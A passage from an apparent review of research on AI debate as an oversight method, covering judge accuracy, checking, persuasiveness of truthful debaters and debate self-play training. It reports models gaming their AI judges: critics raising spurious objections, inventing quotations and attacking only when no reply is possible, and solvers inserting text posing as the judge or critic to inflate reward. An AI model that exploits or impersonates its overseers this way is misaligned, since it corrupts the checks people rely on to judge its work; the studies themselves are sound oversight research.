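| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

When the larger judge erred only after checking, the cause was usually a misleading answer from the checking model. In one case, the honest debater said that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The description included the payment but nothing about a dispute, and the checking model answered "no" when it should have said that the text did not address the question. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then took the confirmation as a reason to believe the debater's other claims. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but this result covers only 39 debates.

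These results are consistent with the theory because the experiment did not meet two of the theory's conditions. The checks were unreliable, and the judge chose what to check. In protocols that narrow a dispute, the opponent picks the claim to check, and the rules specify in advance what follows if it is false. A judge who picks the claim may waste the check on one that both debaters would accept.

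### Whether models argue better for the truth

The judges' success without any checks is harder to reconcile with the theory. The larger judge was right 98% of the time about a fictional world described only in a document it had never seen. If the debaters had played optimally, the judge could not have done better than its initial guess.

A good initial guess may be part of the explanation. The right answers may have sounded more plausible, and the experiment had no judge who saw only the questions and answers to test this. But other experiments also suggest that language models argue better for what is true, or for what they believe. Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 versions of four models. The same debater was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. Some of the advantage came from evidence, because the debaters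 could quote a text.

*AI Debaters Are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by several of the researchers behind Carro and colleagues' experiment, used subjective questions, which have no right answer to quote evidence for. The researchers first measured what the models believed, then found that the models were more persuasive when they defended a position they held. The value argument assumes that a debater can say the same things equally well in every state, but these models apparently could not.

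This helps a judge only to the extent that the models' beliefs are true. If both debaters share a false belief, the one that must argue against it will be at a disadvantage, and the judge is more likely to reach the wrong answer. Shared blind spots therefore affect how well the debaters argue as well as what they look for.

When AI judges discussed a debate among themselves, the truth had an advantage in panels of different models but not in panels of identical ones. Carro and colleagues gave each judge in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a correct or a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for judges in a mistaken minority. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Carro and colleagues say the result from the identical panels could challenge the premise that lying is harder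 than refuting a lie. But it is weak evidence about debaters, because these judges were trying to reach a verdict and many simply moved towards the majority.

The 2025 study found that judges tended to favour whoever spoke second, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at the same time.

### Debaters trained to win

Training could remove any tendency toward honesty that a model starts with, because it rewards whatever wins. The experiments above cannot rule this out. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first successful training study. It assigned each debater an answer to a question about a story that, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, only the debaters could read. Judges became more accurate as the debaters learned to win.

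Two studies from 2026 removed the hidden text and let the model choose its own answer. In each study, one model learned to play both a solver that answers a maths problem and a critic that attacks the solution. A weaker model acted as judge and did not change during training.

Wells and colleagues tested debate on school competition problems, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already solve many of them. The model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues recount. Over time, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

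Solutions improved even though the judge got worse, because training requires only that the solver be more likely to win when it is right than when it is wrong. If the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, training will still favour right solutions, although the judge rejects 70% of them. This judge could be useful for training but not for checking whether a particular solution is correct.

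Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models. Their solver and critic were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison where they rewarded the solver directly for being right.

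| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable because developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

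Some of the delay may come from slower learning rather than from the critic. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the size of each update to a quarter, and the solver learned from only about half of the training examples. A model that learns more slowly also takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses.

The critic behaved much as one would expect in a zero-sum game. Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. They often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when they behaved just like critics instructed to attack. Some of their objections were sound, such as pointing out a step the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

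This balance depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect that debate training without such restrictions will normally teach models to exploit the judge.

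When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer without prior reasoning and in fewer than 50 words, the critic bluffed, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made this judge's verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate. With the ordinary judge, a reply made no difference, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. A reply therefore seems most useful when the judge cannot detect a bluff on its own.

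Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also told some solvers to give wrong answers. The solvers soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, because right answers won more often. This supports the claim that honesty wins, at least in maths, but solvers trained without a critic also learned to ignore it. The judge could recognise good solutions well enough on its own to reward honesty at first. The critic helped by slowing the later drift towards tricks.

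The training also gave some evidence about equilibrium. The researchers matched each version of the solver against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. After about 40% of training, newer versions no longer consistently beat older ones, and the matches showed no clear sign of the endless cycling that simple games can produce. But the versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so this test could have missed slower cycles.

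Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' early trials, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. They cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) that imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts. Adding a critic improved accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic as well added little. If an untrained critic were good enough, developers could avoid teaching a model to win arguments by any means available.

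One last test measured separately whether a critic could recognise the truth and whether it could convey it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers, using solutions from a fixed solver. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Milgrom and Roberts assume that a speaker who knows the truth and benefits from it can prove it to the judge. This critic could recognise the truth and was rewarded for conveying it, but it often failed to convince the judge.
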